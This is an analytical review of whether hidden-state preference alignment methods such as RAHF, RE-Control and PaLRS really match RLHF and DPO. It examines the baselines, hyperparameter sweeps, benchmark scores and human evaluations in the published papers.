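# Whether hidden-state preference alignment methods match RLHF and DPO

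## What are hidden-state methods, and what would count as matching RLHF or DPO?

Hidden-state preference alignment is a family of techniques for making a language model answer the way people prefer. A language model predicts each next word using long lists of numbers, called hidden states, that pass through its layers. These techniques either edit the hidden states directly or train the model to produce better ones. The two standard techniques, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), instead adjust the model's weights based on the text it produces. From 2023 to 2026, several research groups reported that hidden-state methods equal or beat RLHF and DPO with fewer resources.

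A cheap hidden-state method that matched RLHF or DPO would matter a great deal to anyone who cannot afford a large training run. But such a method can easily look equal to DPO when it isn't, because the DPO run was bad or the test was too coarse to separate them.

### Hidden states and preference pairs

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) in a stack of layers. The network keeps a vector for each token, called the token's hidden state or activation, which usually has 4,096 entries in a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so by the upper layers the vector carries information from the whole preceding text. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) describes it as an accumulated representation.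 After the last layer, a final matrix turns the newest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

This additive design lets a researcher change the model's output without changing its weights. If the researcher adds another vector to the running total halfway up the stack, every later layer computes from the altered sum.

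RLHF, DPO and most hidden-state methods start from preference data, which usually comes as pairs: a prompt with two responses, one labelled preferred (chosen) and the other dispreferred (rejected). Two public datasets appear often in this literature. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, and UltraFeedback has about 61,000 prompts in a widely used cleaned version.

### How RLHF and DPO use the pairs

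Both standard methods normally begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the two stages that follow in RLHF. In the first, developers fit a reward model to the preference pairs. This model is often the SFT network with an extra layer that outputs a single number. The fit uses the Bradley–Terry assumption that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $r$ is the reward, $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 2, it is about 88%.

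Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises that difference. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, training can collapse onto a few odd responses that happen to score well. The RLHF baselines discussed here use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm. PPO requires several networks at once, fresh samples throughout training, and careful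 choice of many settings.

DPO removes most of that machinery with a piece of algebra. The objective above has a known best solution, in which each response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Rafailov and colleagues turned this round and wrote the reward as $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the pairs, with $y_w$ the chosen and $y_l$ the rejected response:

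$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The loss compares each response's probability under $\pi_\theta$ with its probability under the reference model. At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both logarithms are zero and every pair contributes a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, regardless of how likely either was at the start.

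The parameter $\beta$ converts changes in probability into reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the gap between the two log ratios must reach 20 before the implied preference reaches 88%. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the gap only has to reach 4. Once a pair reaches that level, further training on it changes the weights only slightly, so a higher $\beta$ tends to keep the model closer to its reference. A poor choice of $\beta$ or learning rate produces a poor DPO run, which a paper may then use as its baseline.

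DPO was itself introduced as a way to match RLHF with less compute. Rafailov and colleagues reported that it "matches or improves" on PPO-based RLHF in summarisation and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Developers can use either method to train all the weights, or they can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. LoRA saves memory, and many of the comparisons below use it for one or both of the methods being compared.

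### Training weights toward target activations

The most useful way to group hidden-state methods is by whether they produce a retrained model, a rule for editing activations while the model runs, or a small module added to an unchanged model.

Representation Alignment from Human Feedback (RAHF) produces a retrained model. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) first teach a model the difference between good and bad responses. One variant fine-tunes a single model to produce preferred responses under one instruction and dispreferred responses under another. The other fine-tunes two models, one on the chosen responses and one on the rejected responses.

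They then feed the same query and response through under both conditions and subtract the hidden states token by token, which gives a difference vector $v_l$ at layer $l$. Using the same response twice keeps the two sequences the same length, so the subtraction lines up. Finally they train a LoRA until the model's own hidden states land on a shifted target, minimising

$$\left\|A_{\mathrm{LoRA},l}-(A_{\mathrm{base},l}+\alpha v_l)\right\|_2,$$

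where $A$ stands for the hidden states with and without the LoRA and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The result runs like any fine-tuned model. RAHF needs no reward model and no reinforcement learning, but it does need two rounds of fine-tuning, so "lightweight" here means lighter than PPO.

### Editing activations during generation

The simplest edit uses a steering vector, a fixed vector added to hidden states to shift the model's behaviour. In their method PaLRS, La Cava and Tagarelli run about 100 preference pairs through a model, average the hidden states for the chosen responses, average them for the rejected ones, and take the difference:

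$$\mathbf{r}_{i,l}=\mu^{(+)}_{i,l}-\mu^{(-)}_{i,l}.$$

The method requires no training. It computes a candidate direction for each token position $i$ and layer $l$, then selects one. During generation, it adds that direction to the hidden states at the selected layer.

Adding a fixed vector shifts the hidden state in the same direction for every prompt. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduce RE-Control, which adapts the edit to the response as it develops. The method uses a value function, a small network that predicts the finished response's reward from the current hidden state. They train it on responses sampled from the unedited model and scored by an existing reward model. In *Pref-CTRL* (2026), which reuses the design, the value function has three layers and outputs a single number; with 4,096-entry hidden states, it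 has roughly 34 million parameters.

During generation the method starts from an edit $u_t$ of zero and climbs the value function's gradient for a few steps, $u_t\leftarrow u_t+\alpha\nabla V(s_t+u_t)$, where $s_t$ is the current state. The next token then comes from the altered state. The formula in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) puts this compactly as

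$$y_t\sim\mathrm{softmax}\left(W(z_t+u_t)+b\right),$$

with $z_t$ the last hidden state before the output layer, and $W$ and $b$ that layer's parameters. Small steps and few of them keep the edit small, which is the job the KL penalty does in RLHF. The danger is similar too: when Kong and colleagues pushed these settings too far, the coherence and diversity of the text dropped to nearly zero.

A third kind of edit uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that encodes a hidden state $h$ into a long list of feature values, most of them zero, and decodes the list back into an approximation of $h$. People can roughly describe many of these features in words, and researchers can turn single features up or down before decoding. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses preference pairs to tabulate which features are more active in chosen than in rejected responses, separately for different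 features of the prompt. During generation, the method looks up the current prompt's features in this table and turns down the output features associated with rejected responses, changing only those already active on the current token. The table comes from simple averaging, without gradient training, but the method requires good SAEs already trained for the model.

### Training a small module that edits activations

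Some methods freeze the model and use gradient descent to learn an edit to its hidden states, a compromise between computing a vector directly and retraining the model. BiPO learns a steering vector from preference pairs instead of taking an average. LoReFT learns an edit that depends on the current hidden state but changes it only within a low-dimensional subspace, which keeps the number of trained parameters down.

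Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, add a search for where to intervene. They zero out the contribution of one component at a time, such as an attention head, and measure whether the preferred behaviour becomes more or less likely. Their method, CAST, then puts small controllers at a few of the influential places. Each controller changes the local state $h$ to $h+\alpha\,g(h)$, where $g$ is either a constant vector or a low-rank matrix applied to $h$. The controllers have between 256 and 16,384 parameters in total, and users can switch them off.

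CAST's training loss has the same form as DPO's, with the controller-free model as the reference, so the two methods differ mostly in where the trainable parameters are. PaLRS differs from DPO much more, because it has no optimisation step.

### AlpacaEval and MT-Bench

Many of the comparisons rely on two benchmarks in which a language model judges the responses in place of human raters.

AlpacaEval consists of 805 fairly simple instructions. The model under test answers each one, and in the version that Liu and colleagues use, GPT-4 picks the better of that answer and one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The score is the percentage of wins, so 50 means the two models are level. Scores depend on the judge. Wedgwood and colleagues use one built on Llama 3 70B and warn that their absolute scores are not comparable with leaderboards that use other judges. After DPO on UltraFeedback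 pairs, Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scores 83.68 and Wedgwood and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model scores 17.39. Because the models and the judges both differ, only the gaps between scores within a single table are evidence about the methods.

MT-Bench has 80 harder questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories including reasoning, coding and role-play. The judge, GPT-4 in the original set-up, scores each answer out of ten rather than comparing it with another model's answer, and the final score is the average. Liu and colleagues report first-turn scores in their main results and second-turn scores in an appendix, while Wedgwood and colleagues use GPT-4o as the judge. Scores on both benchmarks reflect any biases the judge has, such as a preference for certain styles.

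### Four claims behind the word "matches"

Papers on hidden-state methods tend to run together four claims of very different strength:

1. The method makes the model better than it was before.
2. The method does as well as the DPO or PPO run that the same authors carried out.
3. The method does as well as a well-tuned DPO or PPO run.
4. The method does as well as what developers currently achieve with their full post-training, meaning everything they do to a model after its initial training on raw text.

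Wedgwood and colleagues' results for Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, show that a method can beat DPO on a benchmark without improving on the starting model. On AlpacaEval, their hidden-state method scores 20.00 and their DPO run scores 17.39, but the starting model, with no preference training, scores 21.12. On MT-Bench, both methods clearly improve on the starting model's score of 4.39, with the hidden-state method reaching 5.02 and DPO 5.05.

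If a DPO run makes the model worse, that is a warning sign that the baseline is weak, though the judge's preferences could also be to blame. Wedgwood and colleagues say that they used standard DPO settings with a limited search, that more tuning might produce stronger results, and that their evidence does not show uniform dominance over DPO. Their evidence supports the claim that their method matches their own DPO run on some models and some tests, although on Qwen3-8B the DPO run is well ahead on both benchmarks. Whether the method matches a well-tuned DPO run remains open. Answering that would take more work on tuning DPO, which researchers proposing a new method have little incentive to do.

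Hidden-state methods are even further from matching current post-training. Papers typically compare them with one round of DPO or PPO on one public dataset, using a model with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Developers now combine several stages, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct. A method could match the best possible single round of DPO and still fall well short of this multi-stage training.

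### A matched comparison

In a matched comparison, both methods use the same starting model, data, tuning effort, decoding settings (such as sampling temperature and maximum length) and evaluation. Any other difference between the two setups could also explain the result.

Published comparisons partly meet this standard. Liu and colleagues start all their methods from the same fine-tuned model, which removes an obvious confounder. Zhang and colleagues use DPO checkpoints released by others. They call DPO an "evaluation-matched reference" and state that training data and compute are not matched, so a gap in either direction might come from the data.

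Defenders of hidden-state methods have a fair objection to comparing them with DPO on equal data. If PaLRS needs only 100 preference pairs, giving it the thousands that DPO gets hides that advantage, while limiting DPO to 100 pairs handicaps DPO. A fair evaluation would therefore run DPO on both amounts. Running it on the same 100 pairs tests data efficiency, and running it on the full dataset tests whether the hidden-state method can replace what a developer would otherwise do. An abstract is misleading if it presents a result from the 100-pair comparison as evidence that the method can replace full-data DPO.

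Equal tuning effort is harder to define because the methods have different settings and take very different amounts of time per attempt. Researchers can try fifty steering strengths in the time one DPO run takes. That speed is a real advantage if they choose the best strength on separate validation prompts, but if they choose it on the test prompts, the score partly reflects luck. Readers therefore need to know how many settings researchers tried for each method and which data they used to choose among them.

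### How close is close enough

Even a perfectly matched comparison needs a rule for interpreting the result. Kong and colleagues call RE-Control a "competitive alternative" to LoRA-based fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues describe "DPO-competitive" results, and Wedgwood and colleagues also use "competitive". That word does not supply a rule, because it can describe a gap of half a point or five points.

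A usable definition is that a method matches DPO if it is not worse by more than a margin stated in advance. Suppose the margin on AlpacaEval is 3 percentage points, and let $\Delta$ be the hidden-state method's score minus DPO's. The method matches if the whole 95% confidence interval for $\Delta$, the range of true differences that the data leave plausible, lies above $-3$. Drug trials use the same rule, called non-inferiority, when a new treatment is cheaper or gentler than the old one and only has to be about as good. The right margin depends on how much the hidden-state method saves, and reasonable people will set it differently. They have to set it before seeing the results, because someone who already knows about a 4-point deficit could choose a 5-point margin to turn it into a match.

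The more common way to claim a match is to test for a difference and find none, but this doesn't show that the methods perform equally well. If a hidden-state method wins on 8 of 20 prompts and DPO wins on the other 12, a standard significance test finds no difference, because a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided about half the time. But the 95% interval for the hidden-state method's true win rate runs from roughly 19% to 64%, so the two methods could be equal, or the hidden-state method could lose four times out of five. Smaller tests are also less likely to detect a real difference, so an author who wants a tie can get one by collecting less data.

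A test with enough prompts could also show with high confidence that a hidden-state method scores one point below DPO. Under a 3-point margin, that method would still count as matching DPO.

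## Did RAHF beat PPO and DPO?

The claim that a hidden-state method can beat both PPO and DPO starts with RAHF, which Liu and colleagues at Fudan University released in December 2023 and published at the ACL conference in August 2024. They wrote that RAHF outperformed RLHF and several methods without reinforcement learning, both with human raters and on automatic tests.

RAHF mostly beat the PPO and DPO runs in the paper. But the PPO run scored far below plain fine-tuning on AlpacaEval, so beating it there isn't impressive. The win over DPO matters more, because the DPO run was decent and human raters also leaned toward RAHF. That win was narrow, though, and on AlpacaEval RAHF clearly loses to DPO if the steering strength is 1 or 10 instead of 5.

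### How RAHF trains the model

Reading preferences out of hidden states requires a model that already distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Chat models have learned to do this, but a lightly tuned model may not have. RAHF therefore begins with ordinary training on preference pairs, done in one of two ways.

SCIT (single-model contrastive instruction tuning) is the variant with one model and two instructions, a positive one for chosen responses and a negative one for rejected responses. Let $P^{+}$ be the log-probability of a response under its matching instruction, and $P^{-}$ the log-probability of the same response under the opposite instruction. Training minimises

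$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum\left(P^{+}+\log\frac{\exp(P^{+})}{\exp(P^{+})+\exp(P^{-})}\right).$$

The first term is ordinary SFT. The second depends only on the difference $P^{+}-P^{-}$ and falls as the response becomes more likely under the matching instruction than under the other one. If the instruction makes no difference, the two probabilities are equal and this term adds $\log 2$, about 0.69, to the loss. If the response is about seven times more likely under the matching instruction, the term adds only 0.13. DPO's loss has a similar logistic form, but it compares two responses to one prompt, whereas SCIT compares the same response under two instructions.

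Dual is the variant with two separately fine-tuned models, which Liu and colleagues nickname "a good guy and a bad guy".

After either kind of training, RAHF subtracts the hidden states. It pads prompts on the left and responses on the right so that each response token lines up with itself. It caps response length, at 64 tokens for Dual, because the instruction's influence fades as a response goes on. In a 32-layer model, it takes the differences at every second layer from 10 to 20, on the theory that middle layers represent concepts best.

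Finally, RAHF trains a new LoRA to move the starting model's hidden state toward its original value plus $\alpha$ times the difference. For Dual, this takes 2,500 steps of eight examples each.

The main experiments set $\alpha$ to 5, which pushes the hidden state much further than fine-tuning on chosen responses does. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 0.2 in the starting model, 0.5 in the model trained on chosen responses and 0.1 in the model trained on rejected ones. RAHF multiplies the difference between the two trained models, 0.4, by $\alpha$ and adds the result to the starting model's value. With $\alpha$ at 1, the target is 0.6, close to what the chosen-response model already produces. With $\alpha$ at 5, the target is 2.2, more than four times that model's value.

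The AlpacaEval scores are consistent with this. With $\alpha$ at 1, Dual scores 73.74, almost the same as the 73.48 for SFT on the chosen responses. Nearly all of Dual's advantage over SFT comes from raising $\alpha$ above 1.

The preliminary training matters too. Liu and colleagues tried skipping it and extracting the difference from the original model, as Zou and colleagues had done in the 2023 work on representation engineering that inspired RAHF. The result scored 4.407 on MT-Bench, below SFT's 4.772 and Dual's 5.736. A version trained on the chosen responses but not the rejected ones scored 5.219. RAHF is best understood as fine-tuning a model and then amplifying the changes, and without the preliminary training the model apparently doesn't contain enough to amplify.

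### The main results

The main experiments use LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on HH-RLHF to get a common starting model, then trained that model with each method on UltraFeedback. They generated every model's output with the same repetition penalty, 1.2.

The baselines were SFT, PPO, DPO and hindsight instruction relabelling (HIR). Like SCIT, whose first stage builds on it, HIR trains one model on good and bad responses under different instructions. The last column below gives the average score on six knowledge and reasoning tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard.

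| Method | AlpacaEval (% wins) | MT-Bench (both turns) | Six-test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | not reported | not reported | 54.94 |
| SFT on chosen responses | 73.48 | 4.772 | 55.94 |
| HIR | 61.81 | 4.541 | 55.39 |
| PPO | 44.69 | 4.784 | 56.22 |
| DPO | 83.68 | 5.678 | 56.50 |
| RAHF-Dual | 86.98 | 5.736 | 56.58 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 87.44 | 5.506 | 57.27 |

Dual beats DPO in every column, a good result for a new method, but the margins vary widely. It leads by 3.3 points on AlpacaEval, or about 27 of the 805 instructions. Its lead is 0.058 on MT-Bench, or about nine extra marks in total over 160 answers, and 0.08 points on the six tests.

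SCIT beats DPO by 3.8 points on AlpacaEval but trails it by 0.17 on MT-Bench. Only Dual beats DPO on both benchmarks. "RAHF" as a whole does so only if the better variant is picked for each benchmark, which gives RAHF two attempts to DPO's one.

Liu and colleagues overstate RAHF's MT-Bench results. In their detailed scores, RAHF has the highest first-turn score in four of the eight categories (role-play, reasoning, maths and humanities), not the six they claim. DPO leads in writing, extraction and STEM, and PPO leads in coding. They also describe RAHF as notably superior in reasoning, role-play and STEM, but in STEM DPO scores 9.1, SCIT 8.7 and Dual 8.3. In reasoning, Dual scores 5.2, DPO 5.1 and SCIT 3.6. Dual's lead over DPO there equals one extra mark on one of the category's ten questions.

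The same set of scores also contains an error. SFT's first-turn average is listed as 6.013, which would put it ahead of SCIT's 5.925, but SFT's eight category scores average 5.156. Its overall score of 4.772 is consistent with the category scores, so the mistake appears to be in one cell. Correcting it helps RAHF, but the listed figure would mislead a reader who looked only at the averages.

The six-test average has little to do with preferences, since it includes school science questions and grade-school arithmetic. It is mainly useful here for checking whether alignment training damaged the model, and none of the methods did much damage. SCIT's best result is on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It scores 52.34, compared with 50.51 for DPO and 42.71 for the starting model.

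### Why the PPO run was so weak

PPO scored 44.69 on AlpacaEval, almost 29 points below a model that had only learned to imitate the chosen responses. At that score, PPO lost to the reference model, text-davinci-003, more often than it won. Human raters also judged PPO poorly, as GPT-4 had. They preferred SCIT's answer to PPO's in 88 of 100 comparisons and PPO's in only one.

Part of the explanation may be which model PPO started from. Liu and colleagues state that they initialised all the models from the HH-tuned model. They also describe PPO as optimising a supervised fine-tuned model, which could be the HH-tuned model or one further fine-tuned on the chosen responses in UltraFeedback.

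The two starting points would be very different. Training a model to imitate UltraFeedback's chosen responses is enough to reach 73.48 on AlpacaEval. If PPO started from the HH-tuned model, the model skipped this training and had to learn the style of a good UltraFeedback answer by sampling and scoring its own responses, while a KL penalty (with a coefficient of 0.2) discouraged it from moving away from the HH style. That would be a handicap that RLHF developers normally avoid.

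The PPO model is unlikely to have collapsed completely into nonsense. It is level with SFT on MT-Bench and has the best arithmetic score of any method, 17.51 on the GSM8K test. Its TruthfulQA score rose from the starting model's 42.71 to 48.22, so the training did change the model. Liu and colleagues do not give an AlpacaEval score for the starting model, which would help to show whether PPO improved a poor model a little or made a better one worse.

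The cause could also be the reward model, the learning rate, or any of the other settings that make PPO hard to run. Whatever the cause, a developer who got this result would fix the run, or give up and use the SFT model. The comparison shows that RAHF beat one bad PPO run, but it offers almost no evidence about PPO done properly.

If a competent research group can follow the usual PPO recipe and get a worse result than SFT, that still gives some support to methods that are easier to get right. Liu and colleagues make this argument when they complain that PPO is unstable and sensitive to settings. But a method can be easier to get right without being better, and showing that RAHF is easier would require many attempts with both RAHF and PPO.

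### How good the DPO run was

The DPO run is a much better baseline. It gained 10 points over SFT on AlpacaEval and 0.9 on MT-Bench, so the training worked.

The DPO baseline also scores well against outside models, which a broken run would not have done. On the original *AlpacaEval* leaderboard, which uses a GPT-4 judge and the same reference model, ChatGPT scores 86.1 and Claude 88.4, each with a standard error of a little over one point. Vicuna-13B, an open model with almost twice as many parameters, scores 70.4. DPO's 83.68 is just below ChatGPT's score, and SCIT's 87.44 is between ChatGPT's and Claude's. These scores don't show that a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 was as good as Claude.

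A decent run can still score several points below the best one, and there are three reasons to think DPO might have scored higher.

The first is DPO's odd starting point. Liu and colleagues used Dual's "good guy", the copy fine-tuned on the chosen responses, as the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. DPO normally starts from an exact copy of its reference, but the paper also states that every method started from the HH-tuned model. If both descriptions are accurate, DPO began training with a reference that didn't match it, which is unusual and may have hurt its performance. More probably, DPO started from the "good guy" and the general statement was slightly imprecise. DPO would then have had a fair start, and quite possibly a better one than PPO.

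The methods also trained on unequal amounts of data. Liu and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into parts and trained DPO on only the first, while RAHF and PPO, which each have two training stages, used two. RAHF's second stage runs each response under both conditions and doesn't obviously need to know which response people preferred, so DPO may have had nearly as many useful labels as RAHF. But DPO still trained on less of the kind of text that the methods are meant to teach. A developer choosing between the two would give DPO all the data, so RAHF should be compared with DPO trained on all of it.

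Liu and colleagues report just one DPO configuration. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models after pretraining, recalls that DPO took off only after people had found suitable data and "surprisingly low learning rates". DPO came out in May 2023 and RAHF that December, so good recipes for DPO were still new. This run may have used a good recipe, but a single configuration from 2023 is a poor guide to what DPO can do, particularly when the gap is under four points.

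### Steering strength and layer choice

RAHF got more exploration than DPO, at least in the published results. Liu and colleagues tried three values of $\alpha$ and three sets of layers, and the AlpacaEval scores move a great deal:

| Setting | RAHF-Dual | RAHF-SCIT |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=1$, layers 10 to 20 | 73.74 | 70.28 |
| $\alpha=5$, layers 10 to 20 | 86.98 | 87.44 |
| $\alpha=10$, layers 10 to 20 | 70.67 | 67.50 |
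| $\alpha=5$, layers 2 to 12 | 58.32 | 62.40 |
| $\alpha=5$, layers 20 to 30 | 26.93 | 76.25 |

Only the combination of $\alpha=5$ and layers 10 to 20 beats DPO's 83.68. With $\alpha$ at 1 or 10, both variants score 10 to 16 points below DPO, and SCIT falls below plain SFT. Dual drops even further, to 26.93, when it works on layers 20 to 30. Liu and colleagues suggest that differences between activations are larger near the top of the network, so the same $\alpha$ changes the activations much more there, and that Dual's score falls more than SCIT's because its two source models have diverged.

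Liu and colleagues may have chosen $\alpha$ and the layers by looking at AlpacaEval, which is supposed to be the test. They write that they followed earlier representation engineering work by Zou and colleagues for both settings. If so, they set the values before seeing any AlpacaEval scores, and the sweep was only a later check. However, the sweep covers only the benchmarks that appear in the results, and they name no separate validation set, so readers can't verify that the settings came first.

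Even if $\alpha$ was chosen on AlpacaEval, luck cannot explain much of the score. The best setting beat the next best by 13 points, and the standard error is about one point, so an $\alpha$ of 5 does work better than 1 or 10 on prompts like these.

The larger problem is that the method needs a good $\alpha$, and the best value differs between tests. On the six knowledge and reasoning tests, SCIT's average rises from 55.78 at $\alpha=1$ to 57.27 at 5 and 57.72 at 10. A developer who tuned SCIT on those tests would choose 10 and get a model that scores 67.50 on AlpacaEval, 16 points behind DPO. Dual's average is highest at 5, but at 10 its arithmetic score falls from 15.16 to 9.25. So $\alpha$ has to be tuned on something that resembles the final use, which is usually possible but takes work.

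The same sweep is also the best reason in the paper to distrust the DPO comparison. If a paper proposing DPO had used RAHF as a baseline and tested it only at $\alpha = 1$, RAHF would have scored about the same as SFT and lost comfortably to DPO, and nothing in the results would have looked wrong. In DPO, $\beta$, the learning rate and the length of training play a similar role to $\alpha$, since they all affect how far the model moves from its reference. Liu and colleagues show what happens when RAHF's strength is set too low or too high, but they report DPO at only one strength.

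### The test on Mistral-7B

Results from one base model are weak evidence that a method works generally, so Liu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Mistral-7B, a stronger model, comparing Dual with SFT and DPO.

| Test on Mistral-7B | SFT on chosen responses | DPO | RAHF-Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (% wins) | 87.24 | 91.63 | 94.19 |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 5.44 | 5.54 | 6.04 |
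| MT-Bench, second turn | 4.83 | 4.81 | 6.08 |
| MT-Bench, both turns | 5.14 | 5.18 | 6.06 |

On Mistral, RAHF-Dual wins again, and the pattern on AlpacaEval is similar to the one on LLaMA2, with a lead of 2.6 points over DPO. This is worthwhile support for the LLaMA2 result, which would have had a fair chance of reversing here if it were an accident. There is no PPO or RAHF-SCIT run on Mistral, so the claim about PPO rests on the single LLaMA2 run.

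RAHF's lead over DPO on MT-Bench grows from 0.06 on LLaMA2 to 0.88 on Mistral, but the DPO run on Mistral doesn't look sound. DPO improved on SFT by 0.9 points on LLaMA2 but by only 0.04 on Mistral. Its overall score was also lower on Mistral (5.18) than on LLaMA2 (5.678), although SFT did better on Mistral. Liu and colleagues say that they continued with the previous set-up for this experiment. If that included DPO's settings, those settings may not have suited the new model.

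RAHF may also need less adjustment when moved from one model to another, which would be a practical advantage, but two base models are too few to tell whether RAHF is robust or DPO was unlucky. Dual scored 6.08 on the follow-up questions, with no drop from the first turn, while the other two methods lost at least 0.6 points. With LLaMA2, however, Dual fell from 6.195 to 5.276, so it does not consistently hold its score on follow-ups.

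### What the human raters preferred

The human evaluation is the most convincing part of the RAHF paper. Many later comparisons rely entirely on model judges. Six volunteers compared 100 dialogues each. They saw a query and two responses marked A and B, and either chose the more helpful, truthful and harmless one or said the two were similar.

Against DPO, the raters gave SCIT 41 wins, 38 ties and 21 losses. Dual had 35 wins, 43 ties and 22 losses. (The paper gives these as proportions. Six volunteers with 100 dialogues each produce 600 judgements, exactly enough for 100 in each of the table's six comparisons, so the percentages are presumably also counts.)

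A simple way to check such results is a sign test, which drops the ties and calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least this lopsided. For SCIT's 41 wins to 21, that is about 1.5% of the time. Doubling this to account for RAHF's two variants gives 3%, still below the usual 5% threshold. For Dual's 35 to 22, the figure is 11%, so the raters' preference for Dual could easily be chance.

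Dual's result seems to be stronger evidence that RAHF matches DPO than that RAHF beats it. The 95% interval for Dual's true share of the decided comparisons runs from about 48% to 74%, so Dual might be no better than DPO, but it is unlikely to be much worse on these dialogues. SCIT's interval runs from about 53% to 78%. Both results are encouraging for anyone who only wants a method as good as this DPO run.

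These calculations account for chance in which dialogues were sampled, but not in who rated the responses. With 600 judgements for 600 comparisons, each pair of responses apparently had only one rater, so agreement between raters can't be measured. If each volunteer rated all the pairs in one matchup between methods, which is possible given the numbers, the SCIT result would reflect one person's taste. Having two or three people rate every pair would have fixed this with a modest amount of extra work.

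It is also unclear how well the raters could judge truthfulness. Liu and colleagues print some sample answers to show what RAHF does better, including answers to a prompt that asks for a table of the planets and their dimensions. They praise both RAHF answers for "accurate, quantitative information". But Dual's table gives the mass of Mercury as about 303 million kilograms, when the correct figure is about $3.3\times10^{23}$ kilograms. SCIT gets Mercury right but gives Saturn's mass as $9.50\times10^{26}$ kilograms, while Dual gives the correct figure of $5.68\times10^{26}$.

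Another prompt is a request for a summary of a company called Lottadigital. PPO's answer describes a marketing agency founded in 2015, while Dual's describes a lottery business founded in 2016 with offices in Malta and several industry awards. At least one of these descriptions is invented, and probably both are. Liu and colleagues praise Dual's answer for its detail about the company's founding and achievements. If the volunteers judged answers the same way, some of RAHF's 41 wins may have come from giving more detail, whether or not it was true.

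## Do edits made while the model is generating match PPO and DPO?

RAHF retrains the model. RE-Control and PaLRS instead change the hidden states during generation and leave the weights unchanged, so developers can turn the alignment off or replace it without retraining. Many developers would accept slightly lower quality for that flexibility, and the results in both papers suggest that the loss would be small.

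So far the evidence doesn't show that edits made during generation match PPO and DPO. RE-Control scored above both on average reward, but the scores came from the reward model that had guided its edits. When another group reran it with independent judges, DPO beat it in 11 of 12 comparisons. On maths and code, PaLRS beat the DPO runs in its paper, but those runs lasted at most about 40 training steps and seem to have taught the models very little.

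### The RE-Control experiments

Kong and colleagues presented RE-Control at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. They tested it on HH-RLHF and on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), in which each prompt is a Reddit post and the preferred response is the comment that users rated higher. They used Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B for HH-RLHF, and Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B for SHP. All three models had already been tuned to follow instructions.

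Most of the paper compares RE-Control with other methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, and it does well against them. GPT-4 scored the model's response and the dataset's preferred response out of ten for 300 HH-RLHF prompts, and the win rate is how often the model's response scored higher. Vicuna's win rate was 57.6% unedited, 66.0% with an added instruction to be helpful, 75.6% with RE-Control, and 80.3% with both. A fixed steering vector reached only 64.3%, so adapting the edit to the response helped.

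PPO and DPO appear in one follow-up experiment, on Vicuna and HH-RLHF:

| Method | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Vicuna-7B | 5.894 | 0.816 | 0.568 |
| DPO | 6.048 | 0.807 | 0.567 |
| PPO | 6.089 | 0.815 | 0.559 |
| RE-Control | 6.214 | 0.824 | 0.579 |

The last two columns help detect broken text. Diversity falls when a response repeats phrases, and coherence measures how close the response is in meaning to the prompt. The methods barely differ on either, so reward is the more useful column for comparing them.

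The PPO and DPO runs look ordinary. Kong and colleagues trained both with small LoRAs for up to 10,000 steps, using a popular open-source library. DPO processed 16 pairs per step, or about 160,000 in total, roughly one pass through the dataset. They list a single configuration for each method, with DPO's $\beta$ at 0.1 and learning rate at $10^{-6}$. For RE-Control, they chose the step size and number of updates that gave the highest sum of reward, diversity and coherence on 1,000 validation prompts.

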